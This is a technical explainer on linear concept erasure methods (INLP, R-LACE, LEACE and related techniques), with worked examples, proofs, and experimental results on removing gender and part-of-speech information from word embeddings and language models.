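# Linear concept erasure in neural networks: R-LACE and LEACE

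## What it means to erase a concept from a network's representations

Concept erasure edits the vectors inside a neural network so that a classifier can no longer use them to predict a chosen property of the inputs. The property might be the gender of the person a text describes, or a word's part of speech. Linear concept erasure aims to prevent prediction only by linear classifiers, which predict from weighted sums of a vector's components. R-LACE (2022) and LEACE (2023) are two linear methods from a line of research that began with gender stereotypes in word vectors.

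### Representations and linear classifiers

A neural network handles a word, a text or an image as a list of numbers, or vector, and each layer computes a new vector from the one before. The vector at a given layer is the input's representation at that layer. When people take representations out of a network and reuse them elsewhere, they usually call them embeddings. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) worked with word embeddings of 300 numbers each, which the word2vec program had learned from Google News articles. In embeddings like these, words of similar meaning have nearby vectors, and differences between vectors reflect relations between the words. The vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" roughly equals both "king" minus "queen" and "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

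In this literature, a concept is a labelled property of the inputs, such as gender. To predict gender from a vector, a linear classifier multiplies each component by a fixed weight, sums the products and adds a constant. It predicts "female" if the total is positive and "male" if it is negative. A concept is linearly readable if some choice of weights predicts its labels better than a guess based only on how common each label is.

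Suppose a network represents eight biographies as points in two dimensions. The four biographies of women lie at (3, 3), (3, 1), (−1, 3) and (−1, 1), and the four of men at (1, −1), (1, −3), (−3, −1) and (−3, −3). The average of the first group, its class mean, is (1, 2), and the class mean of the second is (−1, −2). A classifier that gives the first coordinate a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1 gets all eight right, because the women's biographies all lie above the horizontal axis and the men's all lie below it.

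A probe is a classifier trained to test whether a concept can be read from a network's representations. Probes can be linear or nonlinear, the latter typically a small neural network, and researchers have long disagreed about which kind to use. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a test in which experimenters trained probes on randomly assigned labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising. Nonlinear probes tended to do nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, while linear probes tended to do much worse on the random labels. A nonlinear probe's success may therefore depend more on its ability to memorise than on the information in the representation.

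### The task

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022), which introduced R-LACE, starts from a fixed set of vectors, each with a concept label, and looks for a function r such that the edited vectors r(x) do not predict the labels but preserve as much of the information in x as possible. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) poses the same problem and measures the size of the edit by the average squared distance between r(x) and x. Each requirement is trivial to meet without the other. For example, replacing every vector with zero removes all information about gender, along with everything else in the vectors.

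The function r is applied after training, without changing the network's weights. It edits the vectors at some layer before the rest of the network, or another program, uses them. The main alternative is to retrain the network so that it never produces vectors that reveal the concept. Retraining requires access to the training process and a main task to train on, which are not available for a set of ready-made word vectors.

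### Class means, covariance and projection

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise together and zero when there is no linear trend between them. In the example, if we label a woman's biography 1 and a man's 0, the covariance with the label is 0.5 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second. These two numbers form the cross-covariance between representation and concept. For a two-valued concept, the cross-covariance is proportional to the difference between the class means, here (2, 4), so it is zero exactly when the means are equal.

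A projection is a linear map that removes one or more directions from a vector and changes nothing if applied again. To remove a direction u orthogonally, one subtracts from x its component along u:

x − u (u·x)/(u·u)

where u·x is the sum of the products of matching components. For u = (1, 2) and x = (3, 1) the fraction is 5/5 = 1, and the point moves to (2, −1). The table shows what happens to all eight points when one removes either the vertical direction, which the classifier above relied on, or the direction between the class means.

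| | Original points | Vertical direction removed | Direction (1, 2) removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | (3, 3), (3, 1), (−1, 3), (−1, 1) | (3, 0), (3, 0), (−1, 0), (−1, 0) | (1.2, −0.6), (2, −1), (−2, 1), (−1.2, 0.6) |
| Men | (1, −1), (1, −3), (−3, −1), (−3, −3) | (1, 0), (1, 0), (−3, 0), (−3, 0) | (1.2, −0.6), (2, −1), (−2, 1), (−1.2, 0.6) |
| Class means | (1, 2) and (−1, −2) | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | (0, 0) and (0, 0) |

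Removing the vertical direction stops the original classifier from working, but the class means still differ. A new classifier that predicts "female" whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2 gets six of the eight right. Removing the direction (1, 2) instead makes the two groups identical, but only because they already had the same shape. In real data, groups with equal means can still have differently shaped distributions.

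An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point of the space that remains, in this case the line at right angles to (1, 2). An oblique projection removes the same direction but slides each point along (1, 2) to a different line, such as the horizontal axis. The point (3, 1) then lands on (2.5, 0), and both class means still end up at the origin.

### Why anyone would want this

Fairness was the first motivation for concept erasure. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search engine ranking the nearly identical web pages of two doctoral students, John and Mary, for a query about computer science. Word embeddings place computing terms closer to male names, so an engine that uses them would rank John's page higher. If the embeddings held no gender information, the engine could not do this, however the rest of it worked.

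Researchers disagree about whether this kind of erasure makes predictions fair. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) examines the strictest version, in which representations have the same distribution in every demographic group, so no classifier can tell the groups apart. A predictor using such representations must give positive answers at the same rate in each group. If a disease affects 30% of one group and 10% of another, the two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least 20 percentage points. On a tabular benchmark called Dutch, this kind of erasure widened the gap between the groups' error rates from 0.05 to 0.31. Hiding group membership only among people with the same true outcome gave a gap of 0.03. I think the problem is the goal more than the technique, since even perfect erasure would force these errors.

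The other purpose is causal interpretability, which means finding out which information a network uses. Probing cannot settle this, because a network can represent a concept without using it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on tasks that did not require a given linguistic property and found that probes could recover it about as well as from networks trained on tasks that did. Erasure tests use more directly, by removing the concept, running the rest of the network, and checking whether its behaviour changes.

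In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied this test to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. A linear probe on BERT's final representations detected the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing this information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing coarse part of speech cut it from 94.1% to 61.9%. To check how much harm removing any directions would do, they also removed an equal number of random ones, which left accuracy at 89.7%. Most of the loss therefore came from the particular directions removed to erase part of speech.

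The phrase-boundary result came from runs in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy only slightly, from 57.7% to 56.2%, though random removal lowered it less. Editing the last layer also cannot show whether earlier layers had already used the information.

### From one gender direction to many

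Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and computed the difference between the vectors in each pair. These differences are not parallel, partly because some words have other meanings (as in "man the station"). They therefore applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and one direction accounted for much more of the variation than any other. They then removed the component along this gender direction from the vector of every word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescaled the vector to its original length. They kept the gender component in words that are gendered by definition, but adjusted pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word was equally far from both.

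The edit removed the bias according to the measure that guided it, but Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, still found bias using other measures. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, as judged by their original position between "he" and "she", and clustered the edited vectors into two groups without using labels. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words then predicted the bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. The bias was still detectable because subtracting one direction leaves most distances between words nearly unchanged. For example, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

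Retraining a network to hide a protected attribute can leave the attribute recoverable. In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, tries to predict the attribute from the main network's representations, while the main network learns both to do its task and to make the adversary fail. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used this method to train a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while hiding the race of their writers, which they inferred from dialect. The adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, no better than chance. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary on its representations. This classifier reached 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The adversary's failure had shown only that this particular adversary could not find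 the information at that point in training.

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) qualified part of this in a follow-up, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They repeated the experiments on gender and age and found that the classifiers that recovered these attributes mostly failed on new samples of text, because they had largely learned patterns specific to one dataset. But the same was true for networks trained without an adversary, so the result is little evidence that adversarial training works, and it does not bear on the experiment on race.

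Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, was an answer to both disappointments. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, kept the projection of Bolukbasi and colleagues but let trained classifiers choose the directions:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the current vectors.
2. Project the vectors orthogonally onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which its weighted sum is zero. For a two-valued concept this removes one direction, that of the weights themselves.
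3. Train a new classifier on what remains and project again. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Combine all the projections into a single matrix, which can then edit any new vector.

Each new classifier is trained only on what the earlier projections left, so its weights are orthogonal to all the earlier ones, and each round removes another dimension from the representation. On GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds, and a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. For BERT representations of biographies, they used 300 classifiers. In the fair classification experiments, they trained each round's classifier on people from a single profession, because a classifier can fail to predict gender across a whole dataset and still predict it among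 nurses. They also reported that a small nonlinear network still recovered gender from the edited GloVe vectors with 85.0% accuracy.

They took the number of rounds as a sign that gender occupies dozens or hundreds of directions. But the extra rounds may instead come from how INLP chooses directions, as the eight biographies illustrate. INLP often uses a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible gap, and on those points the widest gap is exactly vertical. The first coordinate also differs between the groups, but it varies so much within each group that the classifier gives it no weight. INLP therefore removes the vertical direction, finds that the horizontal direction still predicts gender, and removes that too, which leaves nothing. A single projection removing the direction between the group means would have been enough. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues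 prove a version of this for linear regression, where the best predictor's weights generally point in a different direction from the covariance between inputs and labels, so INLP may remove more dimensions than necessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) tried the single projection between class means on word vectors and found that it hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP's many rounds.

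Removing more than the target concept matters most when erasure is used as a causal test. To hide fine-grained part of speech from linear probes, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 585 directions from BERT's representations, which reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Removing 585 random directions was enough to reduce it to 56.5%.

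## What has been proved: the R-LACE game and the LEACE formula

To avoid INLP's unnecessary rounds, R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) searches numerically for directions whose removal leaves even the best linear classifier as inaccurate as possible. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs no search, because a theorem gives a formula for the smallest affine edit that erases the concept. An affine edit multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant.

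### The R-LACE game

Let x be a representation with D components and y its concept label. An orthogonal projection P removes k directions from x, and a linear classifier with weights θ gives the result the score θ·Px. A loss function ℓ measures how badly the score fits the label. Ravfogel and colleagues define a game between the classifier and the projection:

min over θ, max over P, of the average of ℓ(y, θ·Px)

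One player adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to lower the loss, and the other adjusts the projection P to raise it. The classifier can always set its weights to zero and ignore the representation, which limits how high the loss can go. The user chooses k, the number of directions P removes, ideally the smallest number that reaches this limit.

For linear regression with squared-error loss, the game has an exact solution. Suppose the representations and labels both average zero, and let σ be the covariance between them. The solution removes the direction σ. Every score θ·Px then has zero covariance with the label, so the best regression has zero weights and its error equals the variance of the labels, which is the highest error any projection can force.

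INLP with linear regression would instead remove the regression weights, which point along Σ⁻¹σ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the representation (the table of covariances between its components). In the eight-biography example, each coordinate has variance 5 and the covariance between them is 2, so the regression weights are proportional to (1, 8), while σ points along (1, 2). Removing (1, 8) leaves the class means at about (0.74, −0.09) and (−0.74, 0.09). They still differ, so INLP needs a second round here too.

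Ravfogel and colleagues found no such solution for logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, so they search for P by gradient steps, small changes in the direction that alters the loss fastest. This is difficult because the set of projections is not convex, meaning that a weighted average of two projections is usually not a projection. In two dimensions, averaging the projection that removes the horizontal direction with the one that removes the vertical direction gives a matrix that halves every vector. Applying this matrix a second time halves the vector again, whereas applying a projection a second time changes nothing.

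R-LACE therefore searches the convex hull of the projections, which contains all their mixtures. Mathematicians call this set the Fantope. Its members are symmetric matrices, which stretch or shrink vectors by fixed factors, their eigenvalues, along a set of perpendicular directions. In the Fantope every eigenvalue lies between 0 and 1, and their sum, the trace, is fixed. The search runs as follows:

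1. Hold P fixed and take a gradient step on θ that lowers the loss.
2. Hold θ fixed and take a gradient step on P that raises the loss.
3. Move P to the nearest matrix in the Fantope. This means shifting all its eigenvalues by the same amount and cutting them off at 0 and 1, with the shift chosen to give the right trace.
4. After many repetitions, round P to a true projection by keeping the D−k directions with the largest eigenvalues and removing the rest.

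A projection that removes k of D directions has k eigenvalues of 0 and D−k of 1, so its trace is D−k. Ravfogel and colleagues give the trace as k, which is the trace of the complementary matrix I − P. For a run with k = 6, they report six eigenvalues close to 1 and the rest close to 0, which is consistent with their matrix being I − P. Because the eigenvalues were already close to 0 or 1, the search had ended near a true projection and rounding changed little.

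The search is not guaranteed to converge. Alternating steps can circle around a solution without reaching it, and Ravfogel and colleagues saw the loss move unevenly in their runs. On word vectors they ran 50,000 iterations, pausing every 1,000 batches to freeze P, train a classifier to convergence and record its loss. They then kept the P that gave the highest loss. Training the classifier fully against a frozen P avoids the problem that Elazar and Goldberg had found in adversarial training.

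The paper describes the relaxed game as convex in θ and concave in P, and good methods exist for solving such games. The claim about P seems to be a mistake. With θ fixed, the score is linear in P and the logistic loss is convex in the score, so the loss is convex in P too. The theory of convex–concave games therefore does not directly apply.

### When no linear predictor beats a constant guess

*LEACE* defines successful erasure as linear guardedness. A representation linearly guards a concept if no linear predictor b + Wx achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss of an averaged prediction is never more than the average of the separate losses. The usual training losses are convex, including squared error, the logistic loss and the hinge loss of support vector machines.

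The main theorem is that a representation linearly guards a concept exactly when every class has the same mean. One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which applies because the loss is convex. For any linear predictor, the average loss over the examples of one class is at least the loss of their average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, this average prediction is its prediction at the class mean. If all the class means are equal, the average prediction is the same for every class, so the predictor does no better than a constant.

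The converse needs the assumption for only one loss. Suppose no linear predictor beats the best constant under the logistic loss. Let the labels be 0 and 1, with a fraction p of the examples labelled 1. The best constant assigns every example the probability p. Since no change of weights can improve on it, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to each weight must be zero there. The derivative for the weight on component j is the average of (p − y)xⱼ, which equals minus the covariance of that component with the label, so all these covariances are zero. With more than two classes, the same calculation applies to each class.

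With more than two classes, the class means are still equal exactly when the cross-covariance is zero, because the covariance between a component and membership in a class equals the class's frequency times the gap between the component's class mean and its overall mean. An affine edit Px + b turns the cross-covariance σ into Pσ, so it produces linear guardedness exactly when Pσ = 0. For a concept with m classes, σ has one column per class, and these columns span at most m − 1 directions, so removing m − 1 directions is always enough.

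This also solves the R-LACE game for logistic regression. R-LACE's classifier has no constant term, so on centred data its fallback is θ = 0, which gives both labels probability one half. At θ = 0, the derivative of the expected loss is −Pσ. If P removes σ, the derivative is zero, and because the loss is convex in θ, no other weights do better. For a two-valued concept, subtracting one class mean from the other therefore gives the direction to remove without an iterative search.

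Two earlier methods already met the condition, but no one had proved that they did. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tried mean projection on word vectors, using a single projection to remove the direction between the class means. Shao, Ziser and Cohen developed spectral attribute removal (SAL), which orthogonally removes the directions that account for most of the cross-covariance. SAL guarantees linear guardedness if it removes all directions with any cross-covariance, and for a two-valued concept it is then identical to mean projection.

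### The smallest edit

Many matrices satisfy Pσ = 0. LEACE picks the affine edit with the smallest average squared distance.

The derivation starts by whitening the data, which means subtracting the mean μ and multiplying by Σ^(−1/2). Every direction then has variance 1 and no two components are correlated. In these coordinates, the covariance between two weighted sums of components is just the dot product of their weights. Being uncorrelated with the label therefore means being perpendicular to the whitened σ, and the closest such substitute for any weighted sum is its orthogonal projection. LEACE removes the whitened σ orthogonally and then reverses the whitening. For a two-valued concept and an invertible Σ, the three steps combine into

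r(x) = x − σσᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ)

where σᵀ is σ written as a row, so that σᵀv means σ·v.

*LEACE* illustrates this with four points labeled +1 or −1, where the label is the second coordinate minus the first. Here σ = (0, 1), and the formula reduces to copying the first coordinate into the second.

| Label | Original | Whitened | σ removed | Unwhitened (LEACE) | Orthogonal edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
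| +1 | (1, 2) | (0.45, 1.34) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1.34, −0.45) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1.34, 0.45) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−0.45, −1.34) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |

The orthogonal edit moves two of the points by 2 and leaves the others alone, for an average squared distance of 2. LEACE moves every point by 1, for an average of 1. The condition Pσ = 0 does not determine which line the points must end on, and LEACE uses this freedom to move them less. The first coordinate carries no information about the label but helps predict the second coordinate, so LEACE can use it to partly reconstruct what it removed.

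In the formula, σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) is linear regression's prediction of the label minus the label's average. LEACE moves each point along σ until this prediction is the same for every point. INLP with linear regression moves centred data onto the same hyperplane, but perpendicular to it. For the eight biographies, both methods place the points on the line where the first coordinate plus eight times the second is zero, but only LEACE's move along σ brings the class means together.

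The same formula is also optimal if some components matter more than others, since the best edit to each component can be found separately. However, an oblique projection, unlike an orthogonal one, can lengthen a centred vector, as when (1, 0) moves to (1, 1). When LEACE's developers applied it throughout some language models, the vectors at certain layers grew without limit. They fixed this by mixing the LEACE matrix with SAL's whenever the edit would increase the total variance. The mixture still guards the concept, because both matrices send σ to zero.

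LEACE is the smallest edit only among affine ones. In a later blog post, EleutherAI, the research group that led the work on LEACE, derived the smallest edit when r can be any function of x. For a two-valued concept, it replaces the linear prediction of the label with f(x), the true probability of label 1 given x:

r(x) = x − σ(f(x) − p) / Var(f(X))

where Var(f(X)) is the variance of that probability across the data. For the four points above it gives the same answer as LEACE, because the label is already a linear function of x. Elsewhere the edit can be smaller, but someone must first estimate f, which is hard in high dimensions.

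### What the guarantee covers

The theorem applies to convex losses, and classification accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose a representation is a single number. Class 0 has the value −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the other 10%, while class 1 has the value 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%. Both means are zero, so LEACE would leave the data unchanged, yet a threshold at zero classifies 90% of the examples correctly.

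Logistic regression would not find this threshold, because the rare mistakes are too far from it. Putting a weight of 1 on the number gives an average loss of 1.18, while ignoring the number gives 0.69. A method that counted mistakes, regardless of their size, would find the threshold easily. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. In this example the AUROC is 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. A logistic regression fitted to the same data would give everyone the same score, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

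*LEACE* proves that, for linear predictors, linear guardedness is equivalent to a fairness criterion it calls "statistical parity". The term there means that every group has the same average score, which does not guarantee that each group receives positive decisions at the same rate. In the example, the average scores are equal, but the threshold gives a positive decision to 90% of one class and 10% of the other.

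The guarantee also depends on knowing σ exactly. In practice, σ and Σ are estimated from a sample, so the class means are equal on that sample but only approximately equal on new data. He and colleagues calculate that when the concept's original signal is strong, the squared gap left between the means, measured in whitened coordinates, is proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples. A logistic probe must fail on the fitting data by construction, so testing it there is uninformative.

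The LEACE formula applies unchanged to continuous concepts, such as age in years, but for these the proof covers only linear regression with squared error.

### Who benefits from a smaller edit

Among projections that remove the same directions, a smaller edit does not preserve more information. For any given x, the outputs of LEACE and mean projection differ only by a multiple of σ, and each can be computed from the other. Applying mean projection to the LEACE output removes the difference and gives exactly the mean-projection output, and applying LEACE to the mean-projection output likewise gives the LEACE output.

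It follows that a linear classifier trained from scratch on either version can learn the same functions, namely all the weighted sums of the original components whose weights are perpendicular to σ. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves the general result that if two projections have the same kernel (the set of directions they remove), linear classifiers refitted without regularisation make identical predictions. Most practitioners use regularisation, a penalty on large weights, to prevent overfitting.

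The choice of projection does matter when the vectors are passed to something whose weights stay fixed, such as the later layers of a network. In the four-point example, a layer that used only the second coordinate would receive 0 for every point after the orthogonal edit, but 1, 1, −1 and −1 after LEACE. Since that layer was built for the original vectors, it is sensible to keep the edited ones close to them, but a small average distance does not ensure that the components the layer needs survive.

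Holstege and colleagues address this with a variant called SPLINCE. Like LEACE, it removes the covariance with the concept, but it also preserves the covariance with a main-task label exactly, and it makes the smallest edit that does both. Suppose the main-task label is +1 for the first three of the four points and −1 for the last. Its covariance with the representation is (0.5, 1), which LEACE reduces to (0.5, 0.5). SPLINCE keeps it at (0.5, 1) by moving the points to (1, 2), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−1, −2). The average squared distance moved is 2, compared with 1 for LEACE.

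SPLINCE and LEACE remove the same direction here, so an unregularised classifier trained afresh would gain nothing from SPLINCE's extra condition, but a regularised one could. To score the two remaining positions +1 and −1, a classifier needs squared weights that sum to 1 after the orthogonal edit, 0.5 after LEACE and 0.2 after SPLINCE, so the regularisation penalty discourages it least after SPLINCE. But SPLINCE is impossible if the covariances of the concept and the main task lie along the same line, because removing one then removes the other.

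## What happened when gender and part of speech were erased

### Gender in word vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested R-LACE on GloVe word vectors. They placed every word on the line running from "she" to "he" and labeled the 7,500 words nearest each end as female-biased or male-biased. Because the labels came from positions along a line, a linear classifier could predict them perfectly before the edit. After R-LACE removed a single direction, the classifier's accuracy fell to almost 50%, which is chance. Accuracy was still above chance after INLP removed 20 directions, and removing up to ten directions with the older method of Bolukbasi and colleagues did not change it significantly.

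They also ran the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures whether one set of words, such as mathematical terms, is closer to male names than another set, such as artistic terms. The size of this association fell from 1.57 to 0.80 with R-LACE and to 1.10 with one round of INLP. Associations of men with science and with careers also fell by about half under R-LACE. The remaining associations narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but they were still substantial. R-LACE brings the averages of thousands of male-biased and female-biased words together, but the short lists of names in the test can still have different averages.

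The edit did little damage to the other information in the vectors. The correlation on SimLex-999, which compares distances between vectors with people's judgements of word similarity, fell from 0.399 to 0.392. The nearest neighbours of 15 randomly chosen words hardly changed.

"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" also describes an experiment that applied R-LACE directly to the pixels of small greyscale photographs of faces. After the edit, a linear classifier detected glasses with an accuracy less than one percentage point above that of always guessing the more common answer. The edit had added something like sunglasses to every face instead of removing the glasses from those that had them. Linear erasure stops a linear classifier from telling which examples have a concept, but it doesn't necessarily remove the concept from them.

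### Gender in biographies

The next experiment tested whether erasing gender would also make predictions of a person's profession fairer. It used about 393,000 short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's profession and gender (male or female). BERT encoded each biography as a vector, and a linear classifier predicted the profession from that vector.

The usual measure is the true-positive-rate gap. For surgeons, this is the difference between the shares of female and male surgeons whom the classifier correctly identifies as surgeons. To get one figure for all professions, researchers square the gaps, average them and take the square root.

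| Representations | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unedited | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| BERT fine-tuned on professions | 96.9% | 85.1% | 0.123 |
| Fine-tuned, then R-LACE, 1 direction | 54.6% | 85.1% | 0.117 |
| Fine-tuned against an adversary | 99.6% | 84.9% | 0.128 |

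Always guessing the more common gender is correct 53.5% of the time. R-LACE reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to this level and lowered profession accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. INLP had to remove about 100 directions to do the same, and it lowered profession accuracy by 7.2 points.

The last row is the adversarial baseline, in which a small nonlinear network was trained to predict gender while BERT was trained to predict professions and make that network fail. The adversary's accuracy fell below 55% during training, which people commonly take as success. New classifiers then recovered gender almost perfectly, and much more easily than they had from Elazar and Goldberg's networks. A linear adversary was no better at removing gender.

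Hiding gender from linear classifiers had a modest effect on fairness. The gap fell by a quarter for ordinary BERT, but for the fine-tuned version it changed by less than the variation between runs. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the connection between the gap and the ability to predict gender is not clear-cut.

On the same dataset, LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance and ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Before the edit, the classifier favoured women most in the professions where women were most common. The correlation between the gap and the share of women was 0.867 before the edit and 0.392 afterwards. The two papers start from different gaps, 0.145 for R-LACE and 0.198 for LEACE, so LEACE's seemingly better results do not show that it is the fairer method.

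The improvement also depended on which classifier made the predictions. The description in *LEACE* is ambiguous, but the 0.084 seems to come from a profession classifier trained before the edit. Refitting the classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% and the gap to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement. This can happen because, as He and colleagues stress, erasing gender across a whole dataset does not erase it among people with the same profession. People who reuse edited embeddings normally train a new classifier on them, so 0.158 is probably more realistic.

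### Part of speech in BERT

The LEACE team repeated the amnesic probing experiment on BERT, using 18 coarse parts of speech and editing one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions over 20 rounds, but a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of classes.

INLP did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE had only a mild effect before layer 8, and its largest effect was at layer 11, the second to last. The damage from INLP may have come from losing hundreds of other dimensions, so its results alone could mislead a researcher into concluding that BERT relies on part of speech mainly in its middle layers. The random control removed only 18 directions, so it doesn't measure how much harm removing any 360 would do.

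After LEACE erases part of speech at an early layer, later layers may be able to recover it from the neighbouring words. A small effect at layer 6 therefore does not show that BERT makes no use of part of speech there.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, revisited the original experiments of Elazar and colleagues with matched controls for every method. They erased a word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence (41 classes), its fine-grained part of speech (45) and its coarse part of speech (12) from BERT's representations. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each erasure, with the accuracy after removing an equal number of random directions in brackets. BERT's accuracy without any edit was 94.1%.

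| Method | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less harm than random removal, so its results don't show whether BERT uses those properties. Elazar and colleagues had found a clear effect for fine-grained part of speech, but the effect disappeared when the experiment was repeated. INLP needed 765 projections to erase the property in the repeat, up from 585, partly because its starting points are random. With mean projection and LEACE, erasing the property always did more harm than random removal. The published figures come from single runs, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that other runs gave similar results.

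The two better methods still give different estimates of the effect. Erasing grammatical relations caused a drop of 14.6 points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE. In theory, both methods remove the same directions and differ only in where they leave the edited vectors, so at least half of the drop under mean projection must come from where it leaves them.

### Erasing part of speech at every layer

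If later layers can rebuild a concept, one remedy is to erase it at every layer. INLP does too much damage for this, and a language model edited throughout with INLP produces gibberish. The LEACE team introduced concept scrubbing, which works as follows:

1. Run a sample of text through the network as far as the input to the first layer.
2. Fit LEACE to these vectors and their concept labels, and apply the edit.
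3. Pass the edited vectors through the layer to get the input to the next one.
4. Fit a new LEACE edit to that input, and continue to the last layer.

The order matters because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive. An edit fitted to the original network would use the wrong class means and covariances for the scrubbed network, and could leave the concept linearly readable.

The team scrubbed part of speech from two families of language models, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia, which predict each word from the words before it. They fitted the edits on about four million tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested them on another four million. A separate program labeled the parts of speech. As a control, they removed as many random directions at every layer as the concept occupied, drawing new ones for each batch of text.

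To stop the vectors growing from layer to layer, the team mixed in just enough of the matrix from spectral attribute removal (SAL) to keep the total variance from rising.

The results are in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. The word-frequency baseline ignores context and predicts each token from how common it is.

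| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

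*LEACE* takes these figures as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. It also argues that using SAL alone would have exaggerated the effect, because SAL damages other useful features.

The same objection applies to LEACE, at least in Pythia. The 160M, 6.9B and 12B models all did worse than the word-frequency baseline after LEACE scrubbing. A model that had lost only part of speech should still be able to use the topic of a text, or the fact that a name has already appeared, so it should beat a baseline that ignores context. The scrubbing must therefore have damaged more than part of speech. A plausible explanation is that the edits pushed the vectors outside the range the later layers had learned to handle, and that the errors built up from layer to layer.

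The random control does not rule this out. It matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the edit, and the directions that separate nouns from verbs probably carry much more of the variance than random ones. The LLaMA results are easier to believe because those models stayed well below their baseline, but the table still doesn't show whether the effect came from losing part of speech or from general disruption.

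### Practical uses

LEACE has been most clearly useful for comparing documents. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used it to remove the language or source of a text from document embeddings. People often search a collection by looking for the nearest vectors, but in a mixed collection these may belong to documents in the same language, whatever their subject. In a collection of Swiss court summaries in German and Italian, one multilingual embedding model ranked the matching summary in the other language first in 17.5% of cases before erasure and 82.6% after.

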